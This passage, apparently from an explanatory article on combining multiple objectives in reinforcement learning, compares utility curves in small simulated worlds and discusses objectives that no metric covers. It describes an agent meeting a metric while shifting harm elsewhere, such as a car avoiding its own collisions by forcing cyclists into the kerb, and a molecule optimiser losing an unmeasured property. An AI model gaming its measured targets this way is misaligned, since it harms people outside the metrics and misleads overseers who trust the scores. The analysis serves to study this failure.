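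The shape of the curve for gains also matters. In another task, agents needed food and drink and could also collect gold. An agent maximising a plain sum stayed with one resource and neglected the others. Two agents with concave utilities balanced food and drink, but one used a curve that capped the value of any gain. When gold was worth 16 times as much as food, the agent with the cap spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps collecting gold, compared with 258 for the agent using SFELLA. Beyond a certain point, making gold more valuable led the agent with the cap to collect it less often. These were tiny simulated worlds with two or three objectives, so they illustrate how the curves work but are weak evidence of how a car or a large language model would behave.

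### Objectives without a metric

All these rules use measured scores, so none can protect an unmeasured objective. A strict limit may also shift harm to outcomes the metrics don't cover. For example, a car with a limit on its own collisions could meet it by forcing cyclists to swerve into the kerb to avoid being hit.

The available ways to protect what the metrics miss are indirect. One is to penalise the agent for drifting from a policy that already behaves acceptably. In C-MORAL, this did not always work. Gao and colleagues wanted each modified molecule to resemble the original, but their reward formula had no term for similarity, although training did penalise drift from the original model. With the geometric mean, average similarity stayed at 0.58, the same as before training. With the plain average, it fell to 0.35 under GRPO and 0.28 under GDPO, despite the penalty. Gao and colleagues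 detected the drop only because they measured similarity separately.
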